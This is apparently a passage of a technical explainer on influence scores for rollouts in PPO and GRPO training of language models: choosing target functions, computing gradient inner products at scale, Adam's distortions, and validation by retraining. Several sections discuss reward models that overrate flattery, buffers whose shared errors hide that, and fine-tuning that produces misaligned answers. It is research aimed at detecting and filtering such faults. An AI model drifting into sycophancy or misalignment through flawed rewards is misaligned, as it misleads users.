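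Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO makes large units even harder to interpret. It makes the squared advantages of any group with mixed rewards add up to $G$, whether one response succeeded or half of them did. As Nautiyal observes, the size of a step's gradient therefore tracks how many of its groups had mixed rewards rather than what the model learned from it.

In GRPO, the group of responses to one prompt is the smallest unit for which the two meanings of removal coincide. The group's advantages don't depend on rewards outside it, so holding the remaining advantages fixed gives the same result as recomputing them. A group score indicates whether training on a prompt moved the target, so it suits decisions about prompts. Jia and colleagues compare their own filter with two earlier methods that select data at this level, LearnAlign and GradAlign. But a group score can't separate the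 right answer from the wrong ones. Finding out which responses moved the target requires scoring them individually, and therefore choosing a meaning of removal.

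## Choosing the behaviour or goal to score against

The records of action $a$ in the four-record example scored 0.125 because the target was $\log\pi(a)$. With $\log\pi(b)$ as the target, all four scores would have had the opposite sign, and the misjudged record would have scored as the most helpful. Targets for language models can conflict in the same way. *Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports responses that pushed a model towards harmlessness and away from helpfulness. The score formula uses only the target's gradient, so choosing a target means choosing which direction in parameter space gets a positive score.

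### One action in one state

The simplest target is the log-probability of an action $a$ in a state $s$:

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta)=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Hu and colleagues use the log-probability of an action to find, for example, which records led a simulated car to slow down when it is close behind another vehicle. For a language model, the action can be a single token or a whole response, whose log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The logarithm measures relative change, so a rise from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as a rise from 40 to 80 percent.

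This target doesn't use reward, so it doesn't depend on whether the action is good, but it assumes that one state can represent the behaviour. A record that trained the car to slow down in dense traffic might score near zero if the chosen state is an open road with a single truck ahead.

The gradient also shrinks as the policy becomes more certain of the action. For a softmax policy, the derivative of $\log\pi(a)$ with respect to the action's own logit is $1-\pi(a)$, which is only 0.01 when the policy picks the action 99 percent of the time. Scores for an established behaviour are therefore small for nearly every record, which makes their sizes hard to compare between rounds.

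### Expected return, and a substitute for it

The natural target for finding which records make the policy better at its task is the expected return, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$, which is the average total reward $R(\tau)$ over the episodes $\tau$ that the policy generates. Hu and colleagues give two reasons not to use it. The episodes change whenever $\theta$ does, so there is no fixed validation set on which to measure the policy. Total reward is also very noisy. In FrozenLake, for example, a good first move earns nothing if the agent falls into a hole three moves later.

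Their substitute is

$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat A_i\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i).$$

The $n$ states $s_i$ and actions $a_i$ come from a frozen reference policy, and $\hat A_i$ is the estimated advantage of each action under that policy. All of these stay fixed while $\theta$ varies. The target rises when better-than-average actions become more probable and worse-than-average ones become less probable. Hu and colleagues use the policy at the start of the round as the reference, so the round's own buffer supplies all the data and no extra sampling is needed.

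Liu and colleagues prove that, with exact advantages and unlimited data, the gradient of $f^{\text{return}}$ at the reference policy equals the gradient of the discounted expected return, up to a constant factor. Under those conditions, $f^{\text{return}}$ is a good substitute for the expected return. In practice, the value model's advantage estimates and the finite buffer both add error.

The match holds only at the reference policy. If that policy has two equally probable actions with advantages $+1$ and $-1$, then $f^{\text{return}}$ is half the difference between their logits. That difference can grow without limit, while the expected return stops rising once the policy always takes the better action. The surrogate therefore gives a direction in which to improve the policy from $\theta_k$, but its value far from $\theta_k$ doesn't measure performance.

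The reference could also be the policy at the end of the round, which has moved some way from $\theta_k$. Liu and colleagues tested this over windows of several rounds on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. They got the highest final return when they paired the policy from the end of the window with fresh rollouts from that policy. Final return was lower when they paired the policy from the start of the window with its own buffer, or the end policy with data from the whole window. But a filter has to act before the update, when the end policy doesn't exist yet, so it can use this reference only by training twice.

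### A version for whole responses

When a language model trains on human feedback, the token-level advantages in $f^{\text{return}}$ mix the reward model's grade for the finished response with the penalty for drift, which applies at every token. Hu and colleagues therefore changed the target to

$$f^{\text{seq}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat A_i^{\text{last}}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

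The sum runs over the $m$ responses in the buffer. Every token in response $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$ now has the same weight, $\hat A_i^{\text{last}}$, which is the advantage at the response's last token, where the grade arrives.

In the detoxification test, a model with 2.7 billion parameters continued short prompts with 30 tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. Filtering with $f^{\text{return}}$ improved faster than ordinary PPO at first, but soon plateaued and ended at the same level. Filtering with $f^{\text{seq}}$ clearly beat both. One task with three seeds is weak evidence about language models in general, though it makes sense that a target tied to the final reward would do well when that reward is what matters.

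Before any normalization, the last-token advantage is the final reward minus the value model's prediction just before the last token. If the value model could accurately predict the reward from an almost complete response, this difference would be near zero however good or bad the response was. So $f^{\text{seq}}$ works only while the value model is still fairly inaccurate at the end of a response.

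The choice between the two targets hardly matters in GRPO, because all tokens in a response share one advantage. This makes $f^{\text{return}}$ and $f^{\text{seq}}$ the same apart from any division by response length.

### Examples from outside the buffer

A small set of outside examples can define the goal instead. Shu and colleagues do this in I-PPO, their filtering method for reasoning tasks, with a set $D$ of problems and human-preferred worked solutions. Their target amounts to

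$$f^{\text{val}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

which they write as a supervised loss with a minus sign. They use a dataset's official validation split, or a random tenth of the training data where there is none. When they reduced the set to three quarters of its size, the results for a one-billion-parameter model largely held up, and with half of it they were somewhat worse.

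$f^{\text{val}}$ contains no advantage, so an error in the value model or the reward can't change the direction of its gradient, though it can still distort the gradient of the rollout being scored. The target assumes that the policy improves as these particular solutions become more probable. That is reasonable for school mathematics, where good solutions look much alike. But because the target rises with the probability of certain texts rather than of a right answer, a correct solution in an unusual style could score below a wrong one with conventional phrasing.

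Gong and colleagues' method, InfOES, needs only prompts to define its target. In every round, the current policy answers eight validation prompts, and $f^{\text{return}}$ on those answers is the target. The prompts come from a safety dataset and represent harmlessness or, in separate runs, helpfulness. To reduce noise, the policy answers greedily, choosing the most probable token each time. The match with the true return gradient requires answers sampled at random from the policy's probabilities, so greedy answers make the target somewhat less accurate but more stable.

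Gong and colleagues give examples with harmlessness as the goal. A response that listed car parts worth stealing scored $+0.50$ because the reward model had graded it very low, so training on it pushed the policy away from such answers. A decent reply to a question about humiliating someone scored $-0.53$ because the reward model had wrongly graded it low too. A failed answer to a mathematics problem scored $-0.46$, which they attribute to the task being unrelated to harmlessness. The same response could well score positively against a target built from mathematics problems, since training pushes the policy away from a failed answer.

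Gong and colleagues found that eight prompts could define a useful target for a goal as broad as harmlessness. They used a small model and a mixture of five prompt datasets. The average test reward for harmlessness was 2.41 with unfiltered PPO, 2.92 with a target from eight chosen prompts and 3.01 with 32 prompts. Two sets of eight drawn at random from the harmlessness data gave 2.90 and 2.87. The subject of the prompts mattered more than their number. Replacing two of the eight with random prompts from the mixture lowered the reward to 2.60, and replacing four lowered it to 2.36, slightly worse than no filtering.

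*GradAlign* (2026) uses a validation set to choose training problems, and the main limitation it reports is the same weakness. If the validation problems come from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, but the goal is to do well on the AIME mathematics competition, the method will choose the wrong training problems.

A target built from outside prompts can also reflect the reward model's errors. InfOES uses the same reward model to grade the training and validation responses. If that model scores flattery too highly, flattering answers to the eight prompts get positive advantages, and the target points towards flattery. I-PPO avoids this problem by using human solutions.

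### When a buffer grades itself

Using the round's own buffer as the validation set looks circular, because the scores are supposed to expose faulty advantages, but those same advantages define the target.

The circularity is easy to write down. At the start of a round, the policy gradient of record $i$ is $g_i=\hat A_i\nabla\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$. The gradient of $f^{\text{return}}$ over a buffer of $n$ records is the average of these, $\bar g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i$. Record $i$ therefore scores $\bar g\cdot g_i$, and the scores add up to

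$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar g\cdot g_i=n\|\bar g\|^2\ge 0.$$

When a buffer is scored against itself, the total can't be negative, however bad the advantages are. The scores can identify records that conflict with the rest, but not a buffer that is wrong as a whole.

Hu and colleagues reply that the aggregate is sound even when individual records are noisy. Their target closely resembles the PPO objective, so if PPO is improving the policy, the average direction must be roughly right, and the records that oppose it are probably faulty. In single-round tests, they dropped negatively scored records and retrained from the same starting parameters. This mostly raised the test return, while dropping a similar number at random mostly lowered it.

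The defence depends on PPO improving the policy, but in round 9 of Hu and colleagues' driving task, ordinary PPO made the policy worse, and filtering lowered the return further. They argue that such rounds do little damage as long as the overall trend is upward.

That seems right for errors that are independent from record to record, because averaging reduces them, but averaging doesn't remove an error that the whole buffer shares. Suppose again that the reward model overrates flattery. Flattering responses then have positive advantages throughout the buffer, $\bar g$ points towards flattery, and a frank response with an unfairly low grade can get a positive score because training pushes the policy away from it. If an occasional frank response gets the high grade it deserves, its score is likely to be negative, and the filter deletes it. PPO also keeps "improving" by its own measure, so the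 condition in the defence doesn't reveal the error.

Dynamic Trajectory Valuation (DTV), the mean-gradient filter of Jia and colleagues, drops every unit whose gradient has a negative inner product with the batch's mean gradient. With the whole buffer as the batch and only the policy term in the loss, DTV's reference direction at the start of a round is exactly the gradient of $f^{\text{return}}$, although Jia and colleagues present DTV as needing no separate target function. The practical differences from scoring against $f^{\text{return}}$ are that DTV scores segments or responses instead of single records and often uses much smaller batches.

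Part of their argument for not using a target is unconvincing. They point out that the validation gradient in an influence function is the same for every example, and conclude that each example's gradient determines its value. But the validation gradient still determines the sign of every score, as the switch from $\log\pi(a)$ to $\log\pi(b)$ shows.

DTV relies on the assumption that most gradients in a batch together give a useful direction for the update. Jia and colleagues justify this by supposing that learning is effective, and the defence by Hu and colleagues depends on much the same condition.

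### How a record affects its own grade

In a batch of $b$ units, separating unit $j$'s own contribution to the mean from the rest splits its DTV score into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i\cdot g_j=\frac{\|g_j\|^2}{b}+\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i\ne j}g_i\cdot g_j.$$

Jia and colleagues call the first part the self-term and the second the cross-term. The self-term is never negative, so DTV drops a unit only if the cross-term is negative and larger in magnitude than the self-term. Their leave-one-out variant, DTV-Loo, discards the self-term and multiplies the cross-term by $b/(b-1)$.

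The table below splits the scores of the four-record example in this way, with the misjudged record's advantage set to $+4$. That record's gradient is then $(-2,2)$, and the mean gradient, $(-0.125,0.125)$, points in the wrong direction.

| Record | Self-term | Cross-term | DTV score | DTV-Loo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct record | 0.125 | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.33 |
| Misjudged record | 2 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −2 |

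DTV keeps only the misjudged record and drops the three correct ones, which is the worst possible result. This happens because the mean weights records by gradient length, and the misjudged gradient is four times as long as a correct one. The majority assumption therefore has to hold by gradient length rather than by number of records.

DTV-Loo rejects all four records, which leaves nothing to train on, so the policy does not change. This is better than a change in the wrong direction, but three of the rejected records were good.

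Leaving a record out of its own reference isn't always safer. At an advantage of $+2.5$, the three correct records together outweigh the misjudged one, so DTV keeps them and drops the misjudged one. DTV-Loo still rejects all four, because any two correct records weigh less than the misjudged one.

GRPO has a further complication, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Let $h_i$ be the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability, so that $g_i=A_ih_i$, and suppose that $h_i\cdot h_j=c$ for every pair of responses in a group of $G$. The other responses' advantages add up to $-A_j$, so the cross-term of response $j$ is

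$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\ne j}A_iA_j\,c=-\frac{A_j^2\,c}{G}.$$

If $c$ is positive, this is negative for every response with a nonzero advantage, right or wrong, so DTV-Loo rejects the whole group. DTV keeps the whole group if the $h_i$ have equal lengths, because $\|h_j\|^2$ is then at least $c$.

Real groups are less uniform than this, but answers to one prompt often share a lot of wording. Jia and colleagues compared each response with the others in its group on grade-school mathematics. DTV-Loo rejected many more responses than DTV, often because of cross-terms only just below zero, while the self-term made up most of the DTV score. Shared wording may partly explain these results.

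Jia and colleagues nevertheless recommend DTV-Loo as the default, and DTV when conflicts are weak and the goal is to filter cautiously. Their clearest case for DTV-Loo comes from training on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses, some of which they deliberately corrupted. In one batch, a single pair's self-term was so large that it dominated the scores of the whole batch.

Leaving a record out of the reference may not change its score much in a PPO buffer. A FrozenLake buffer has 2,048 records but at most 64 combinations of square and action, so the average combination occurs at least 32 times. If the value model makes the same error on a move each time, the record's copies remain in the reference and raise its score just as the self-term did.

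### Writing a target for a trait

A trait such as flattery shows across many prompts, so the log-probability of one action is too narrow a target. Expected return doesn't fit either, since it measures reward and the trait may be one that the reward encourages by accident. A better starting point is a set $C$ of passages from the model's real responses in which the trait occurs:

$$f^{\text{trait}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(c,u)\in C}\log\pi_\theta(u\mid c).$$

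Here $u$ is the wording that carries the trait, and $c$ is everything before it, including the prompt and the earlier part of the response. For flattery, $u$ might be the word "brilliant" in an assessment of a weak business plan. The passages should cover many subjects and phrasings, because if every $u$ is "brilliant", the target measures the tendency to use that word rather than flattery in general.

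Writing the passages by hand can produce a target for a different situation. Nautiyal built one target from real uses of "QZXBT", often in mid-sentence, and it matched the training gradient of those tokens on all three seeds. Another target, with the token at the very start of a reply, did not match it on any seed. Predicting a token at the start of a reply can depend on quite different parameter changes from predicting it mid-sentence.

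If the trait has not yet appeared in an early round, one can take passages that show it from a later checkpoint and compute their log-probability at $\theta_k$. These are real responses, though they may be unlike anything the early policy would have written.

A plain log-probability also rises when the policy simply becomes more fluent in that kind of text. A contrast removes much of this effect:

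$$f^{\text{contrast}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(c,u^+,u^-)\in C}\left[\log\pi_\theta(u^+\mid c)-\log\pi_\theta(u^-\mid c)\right].$$

The wording $u^+$ shows the trait, and $u^-$ is as similar as possible without it. For example, both could be the same sentence about the business plan, with "brilliant" in $u^+$ and "risky" in $u^-$. Nautiyal used this kind of contrast, comparing a written sentence containing the planted token with the same sentence containing a neutral word. Taking the context $c$ from real responses puts the contrast in the right setting.

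If $u^+$ and $u^-$ are single tokens, the contrast is the difference between their logits, because both probabilities have the same denominator. Its derivative with respect to those logits doesn't shrink as the trait becomes established, unlike that of $\log\pi(u^+\mid c)$. But the contrast can change without any difference that a reader of the responses would notice. For example, if "brilliant" has a probability of 97 percent and "risky" rises from 0.01 to 0.02 percent, the contrast falls by about 0.69. The alternative wording should therefore be something the policy has a reasonable chance of producing.

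Some traits have no characteristic wording. A response can be sycophantic because of what it leaves out. In that case, a person or a judge model can rate whole responses for the trait, and the ratings can replace the reward in the return surrogate:

$$f^{\text{rated}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(q_i-\bar q_i\right)\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $q_i$ is the rating of response $y_i$ and $\bar q_i$ is the average rating of responses to the same prompt $x_i$. If the responses come from the policy at $\theta_k$, the gradient there approximates the direction in which the average rating rises fastest, up to a constant factor. This target inherits any mistakes in the ratings. It also spreads each rating over the whole response, so a few decisive tokens can get lost among the rest, as they did in Nautiyal's whole-response gradients. Nautiyal leaves open whether scoring individual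 tokens would work any better for a trait like sycophancy.

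## Computing the scores for a large language model

Each score is an inner product of two gradients, and a gradient has one entry per trainable parameter. The network that Hu and colleagues trained on FrozenLake has about 11,000 parameters, so the gradients of all 2,048 records fit in less than 100 megabytes. The language model in their detoxification test has 2.7 billion parameters. At two bytes per entry, one gradient takes 5.4 gigabytes, and the gradients of the 256 responses in a round take about 1.4 terabytes.

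Time is also a problem. Ordinary training processes a batch of responses together and produces only the sum of their gradients. The obvious way to get separate gradients is to run backpropagation (the backward pass that computes gradients) once for each response, but this wastes most of the hardware's capacity for parallel work.

An easy way to solve the storage problem without losing accuracy is to hold no more than two gradients in memory at a time. The program computes the target's gradient and keeps it. It then computes each rollout's gradient in turn, takes its inner product with the target's, and overwrites it with the next rollout's. Shu and colleagues, who compute one gradient per episode, report an average of 0.12 seconds for the loss, the backward pass and the inner product. That comes to about a minute for their buffer of 512 episodes. The other shortcuts save time or make the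 gradients small enough to store.

### Scoring once, at the start of the round

The full score sums inner products over all the gradient steps of a round, and the target's gradient changes at every step. Each round of the detoxification run made four passes over 256 responses with a minibatch size of one, for a total of 1,024 steps. The target, $f^{\text{seq}}$, averages over all 256 responses, so recomputing its gradient at every step would take about 262,000 backward passes per round, compared with 1,024 for the training itself.

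Hu and colleagues compute $\nabla f(\theta_k)\cdot\nabla L_i(\theta_k)$ once per response, at the round's initial parameters, instead of summing over the training steps. Filtering more or less requires this, because the sum would mean training on the buffer twice, first to compute the scores and then again after filtering.

The single score leaves out everything after the first step, including clipping. In the three-step example with the misjudged record, it would have understated that record's harm but given the right sign. The sign can be wrong when the steps are large or there are many of them, because the target's gradient changes direction as the policy moves, so a record that helps at $\theta_k$ may hurt by the last pass.

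Jia and colleagues rescore at every optimizer step, so their scores always refer to the current parameters. This is practical because their target is the minibatch's own mean gradient, which they can compute from the individual gradients without another backward pass.

### Inner products without gradients

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compute the inner products without computing the individual gradients. The method uses the structure of a linear layer, which multiplies an input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give an output $s=aW$. Let $b=\partial\ell/\partial s$ be the gradient of one example's loss with respect to that output. A small increase in the weight $W_{pq}$, which connects input $p$ to output $q$, changes output $q$ by $a_p$ times that increase, and the loss by $a_pb_q$ times that increase. The gradient with respect to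 $W$ is therefore the table of all products $a_pb_q$.

A second example has input $a'$ and output gradient $b'$. The inner product of the two tables is

$$\sum_{p,q}(a_pb_q)(a'_pb'_q)=\Big(\sum_p a_pa'_p\Big)\Big(\sum_q b_qb'_q\Big)=(a\cdot a')(b\cdot b').$$

Suppose $a=(1,2)$, $b=(3,-1)$, $a'=(2,1)$ and $b'=(1,1)$. The two gradient tables have entries 3, −1, 6, −2 and 2, 2, 1, 1, and their inner product is 8. The shortcut gives the same result, $(a\cdot a')(b\cdot b')=4\times2=8$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each table has 16.8 million entries, but the shortcut takes about 8,200 multiplications. Backpropagation produces $a$ and $b$ anyway, and summing the results over all layers gives the full inner product. Wang and colleagues call this the "ghost dot-product", after a similar trick from privacy research for computing the lengths of individual gradients.

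Text makes the formula longer, because each token in a response has its own input and output gradient at every layer. The inner product of two responses becomes

$$\sum_{t,u}(a_t\cdot a'_u)(b_t\cdot b'_u),$$

with one term for every pair of tokens. Two texts of 45 tokens, about the length of a prompt and response in the detoxification test, have 2,025 pairs. Two chains of reasoning with 8,000 tokens each have 64 million, and for the layer above this takes more arithmetic than computing the gradients outright. One can avoid the pairs by keeping the target's gradient for each layer as a matrix $G$ and adding up $a_tGb_t^{\top}$ over the rollout's tokens. This still never forms the rollout's own gradient.

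On GPT2-small, Wang and colleagues found that training with ghost scoring took nearly the same time as ordinary training and was more than 30 times as fast as computing each gradient separately. Hu and colleagues use the same technique. It loses no accuracy, but it needs the target in advance and leaves no gradients to compare with a different target later. It must also hold the activations and output gradients of everything in the pass in memory. If they don't fit, the program must split the batch, which takes longer.

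Jia and colleagues instead let their software compute the separate gradients in parallel. For a full update of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with responses of up to 8,192 tokens, memory limits meant they needed two machines instead of one. Long responses and full updates use a lot of memory even without scoring, so it's unclear how much memory the separate gradients added.

### Adapters, projections and sketches

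Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of trainable parameters by freezing $W$ and training a correction $AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. With a rank of 16, the 4,096-by-4,096 layer has 131,072 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million, so its gradients have 128 times fewer entries.

If the run trains only the adapters, as Jia and colleagues did on grade-school mathematics, the adapter gradient is the full gradient and scoring with it loses nothing. Adapters attached only for scoring are different when the run updates every parameter, because their gradients are for parameters the run doesn't have. The resulting score may still correlate with the real one, but it doesn't estimate a share of the round's change.

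*Influcoder* (2026), a method for supervised data, uses LoRA gradients and replaces the inner product with the cosine, which divides the inner product by the lengths of both gradients. This keeps the sign and prevents long gradients from dominating the ranking. But it also removes information that local attribution needs, because a response with a tiny gradient can outrank one that moved the target much further.

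Random projection can shorten any kind of gradient. The program multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which reduces it to $d$ numbers. With suitable scaling, the inner products are correct on average, but the projection adds noise of about $1/\sqrt d$ to the cosine. Nautiyal calculates that 128 dimensions would add noise of about 0.09, nearly as large as the weakest of the three cosines measured for the planted "QZXBT" tokens. If a rollout's true cosine is smaller than the noise, the noise can easily flip its sign, and a filter that uses the sign then makes the wrong decision.

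Nautiyal used CountSketch, a kind of projection that takes less computation. It assigns each entry of the gradient to one of a fixed number of buckets, multiplies it by a random sign, and adds up each bucket. For example, the vectors $(3,1,0,2)$ and $(1,0,2,1)$ have an inner product of 5. If the first and third entries share one bucket and the second and fourth share another, the sketched inner product is −2, 0, 10 or 12, depending on the signs. These average 5, but two buckets are too few for an accurate estimate. With 65,536 buckets, the noise in the cosine is about 0.004.

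A sketch of that size takes 262 kilobytes. Sketches of all 5.3 million responses in the R1-Zero run would take 1.4 terabytes, as much as the full gradients of a single detoxification round. Engineers could then score old rollouts against a target they chose after training. They would also need each round's starting parameters, $\theta_k$, because the target's gradient has to be computed at the same parameters as the rollouts' gradients.

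CountSketch still needs the full gradient temporarily. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a projection that avoids this by shortening the activations and output gradients separately before multiplying them together. For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, reducing each to length 64 would leave 4,096 numbers. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) uses the same projection for a model with eight billion parameters, where storing a gradient for each example had become the main bottleneck.

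### The slice that missed the behaviour

An earlier version of Nautiyal's program shortened each gradient by keeping only its first 65,536 entries. The model's parameter list begins with the token-embedding table, which has one row for each of roughly 150,000 tokens. The entries kept covered only about the first 43 rows of that table. They excluded the rows for the tokens of "QZXBT" and every other layer of the model, so the scores were not evidence for or against any attribution method.

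Such a bug doesn't crash the program. The model uses the same table to compute its output probabilities, so every row receives some gradient at every prediction and the slice contains ordinary-looking numbers. Nautiyal switched to sketching the whole gradient and recommends verifying that the stored vectors cover the behaviour's parameters and tokens. Another check is to compute a few inner products exactly and compare them with those of the shortened vectors.

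Leaving out layers on purpose can cause a milder form of the same problem. *Influcoder* excludes the embedding table and the output layer because their gradients are noisy. That may be sensible for general text, but it's risky when the target is the probability of one particular word.

### The formula assumes the wrong optimizer

All these shortcuts compute or approximate $\nabla f\cdot\nabla L_i$, which predicts a rollout's effect only if the optimizer moves the parameters along the gradient. Adam doesn't. For each parameter it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and it changes the parameter by

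$$\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon},$$

where the hats mark a correction for starting the averages at zero and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step.

Adam's division can reverse a score's sign. Suppose a model has two parameters whose gradients are typically about 10 and 0.1 in size. The target's gradient is $(1,1)$ and a rollout's is $(-1,0.1)$. Their plain inner product is $-0.9$, so the rollout appears to lower the target. Adam divides the first entry of the rollout's gradient by 10 and the second by 0.1, which gives $(-0.1,1)$ and a score of $+0.9$.

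The running average $m$ causes a different problem, because it carries gradients from earlier rounds into the current one unless the program resets the optimizer between rounds. With the settings of Shu and colleagues, a round has 16 optimizer steps if the filter drops nothing. At Adam's usual setting, $m$ keeps 90 percent of its old value at each step. If the gradient were the same at every step, about 46 percent of the round's movement would come from rollouts in earlier buffers. Scores for the current buffer can't account for that part. In the detoxification run, with 1,024 steps per round, the same calculation gives less than 1 percent.

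*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* measured the damage in supervised training. It removed one example from one step, repeated the rest of the run, and compared the real effects with two predictions. One prediction assumed plain gradient descent, and the other accounted for the deletion's effect on AdamW's running averages. The table gives some of the rank correlations between predicted and real effects, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

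| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The plain formula in this comparison includes the curvature factors that TracIn leaves out, so it is not an especially crude baseline. In a small digit classifier, the optimizer's share of the error grew as the learning rate fell and as fewer steps remained. Local attribution for language models usually involves both a low learning rate and few remaining steps. Shu and colleagues, for example, trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.000001. I-PPO's plain inner products may therefore rank episodes poorly, though nobody has repeated the comparison on a PPO or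 GRPO round.

The AdamW formula needs about three times the memory and computation of the plain one. It also doesn't work with random projection, because Adam scales each parameter separately and a projection mixes the parameters together. Instead of projecting, the experimenters kept a random subset of the parameters, and for the language models they averaged the scores over ten such subsets.

For choosing data during training, they recommend matching the formula to the optimizer and predicting only a few steps ahead. In the digit classifier, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 steps at 0.0001, so they recommend tuning the horizon and learning rate together.

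A partial correction that takes little compute is to divide the target's gradient, entry by entry, by Adam's stored $\sqrt{\hat v}$ before taking any inner products. This accounts for the rescaling but not for $m$ or for the rollout's own effect on $v$. It works with random projection if the division comes before the projection. The ghost formula for pairs no longer applies, because the rescaled table doesn't split into an input part and an output part, but the version with a stored matrix $G$ still applies.

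Hu et al. and Wang et al. both defend the plain formula because it works in their experiments. Their results show that filtering by the scores can improve training. But filtering can help even when many scores are wrong, as long as it removes more harm than good, so its success is weak evidence that any individual score is correct.

### When scoring pays for itself

Scoring took 2.15 seconds per round in Hu and colleagues' detoxification run. The filter dropped about half the responses, which cut optimization time from 85.6 to 40.4 seconds and the whole round from 88.2 to 45.3 seconds. On FrozenLake, scoring took 0.11 seconds per round, and optimization time fell from 2.01 to 1.51 seconds.

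The language-model timings are unusually favourable to scoring. One training pass over the buffer took about 21 seconds, ten times as long as scoring, probably because the program updated all 2.7 billion parameters after every response. With larger minibatches, training would be faster and scoring would take a larger share of the round's time.

A more cautious assumption is that scoring a rollout takes as long as training on it once. If a round makes $E$ passes over the buffer, the filter then has to drop more than $1/E$ of the rollouts to save time within that round. This threshold is a quarter for four passes and half for the two passes that Shu and colleagues use. The latter fits their observation that filtered rounds took longer than ordinary PPO rounds early in training but less time later, when the filter was dropping more rollouts. Many GRPO runs make only one pass, so the filter can't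 save time within a round unless the program reuses the scoring pass for the update. Without that reuse, the filter has to improve learning enough to make up for the time spent scoring.

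## Checking that the scores are right

One can test an influence score by repeating the round without the record. If the record scored −0.25, the target should end up roughly 0.25 higher than it did in the original round. Anyone who saved the round's starting parameters and buffer can run this test.

### Dropping records and repeating the round

Hu and colleagues tested the scores in single rounds by removing whole sets of records. In each round, they retrained from $\theta_k$ without the records that had negative scores against $f^{\text{return}}$, or without a similar number of random records, and compared the result with ordinary PPO. They ran the tests in four environments with three seeds each. They evaluated each policy on fresh episodes, using 1,000 in most tasks and 100 in Highway, the simulated driving task.

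Removing the chosen records mostly raised the test return, while removing random ones mostly lowered it. The random control is important because a smaller buffer also gives a shorter update. With half of the 2,048 records removed, ten passes take 160 gradient steps instead of 320. If the shorter update had caused the improvement, random removal would have helped too.

This is good evidence that the dropped records together were limiting the policy's improvement, but much weaker evidence about any one of them. In the four-record example, training on everything moved the probability of the good action $a$ from 0.5 to 0.562. Suppose a poor scoring method drops the misjudged record and also one of the three correct ones. The probability then rises to 0.622, so the removal looks successful even though half of the dropped records were good. Dropping two records at random gives 0.530 on average,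 which is worse than dropping nothing. A method that is wrong about half of what it drops therefore produces the same pattern that Hu and colleagues found.

Their outcome measure was the test return, which depends on the target function as well as the scores. In round 9 of Highway, PPO's own return dipped and filtering lowered it further. The scores may have been wrong about how the records affected $f^{\text{return}}$, or they may have been right but $f^{\text{return}}$ itself was a poor target. Hu and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, since they say that the signal can become unreliable when PPO fails to improve the policy. Measuring $f^{\text{return}}$ at the end of both versions of the round would help test this. If the filtered version has the higher $f^{\text{return}}$ and the lower test return, the target is at fault. Chance may also have contributed, because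 an average over 100 episodes has about three times the random error of an average over 1,000.

Experiments on supervised fine-tuning show that a removal test can be misleading without a random control. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7 percent of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions, ranked as most responsible lowered the rate to 12.2 percent, but removing 6,000 random examples lowered it to 13.9 percent. Removing examples chosen by a language model that read and judged them brought the rate to zero.

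The same experiment shows why counting the known risky examples a method finds can't replace retraining. EK-FAC's selection contained 71 percent of them. A method based on the model's internal activations found only 68 percent, but removing its selection cut the misaligned answers to 6.1 percent. Some risky examples evidently mattered much more than others.

The results were worse for ordinary fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits such as bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. Whichever method ranked the documents, deleting the top 10 percent mostly did no better than deleting a random 10 percent. The main exception was the habit of refusing harmful requests.

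The random set should also be the same size as the chosen one. Shu and colleagues compared their filter for language models with a baseline that always discarded half the buffer, and the baseline did worse. But their filter discarded a growing share as training went on, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of which responses were discarded from the effect of how many were.

### Testing individual scores

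Over a whole run, noise from fresh sampling usually hides the effect of removing one record, as Liu and colleagues also point out. Within one round, the rerun can reuse the same buffer and minibatch order, so this problem mostly disappears. If the outcome is the target function, there is no sampling noise from test episodes either.

Deleting each record in turn and repeating the update is also fast enough to do for a few rounds of a run, though not for every round. Hu and colleagues needed about two seconds to optimize one FrozenLake round, so testing all 2,048 records would take a little over an hour. Their detoxification round took 86 seconds, so testing all 256 responses would take about six hours, plus the time to reload the model.

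The nearest published experiment is by Liu and colleagues, who held the rollouts fixed and compared TracIn scores with leave-one-out retraining. Over a single round the two correlated highly. This is probably the best direct evidence that individual within-round scores mean what they are supposed to mean. (The agreement was much weaker when they removed sets of records and followed the effect over two rounds.)

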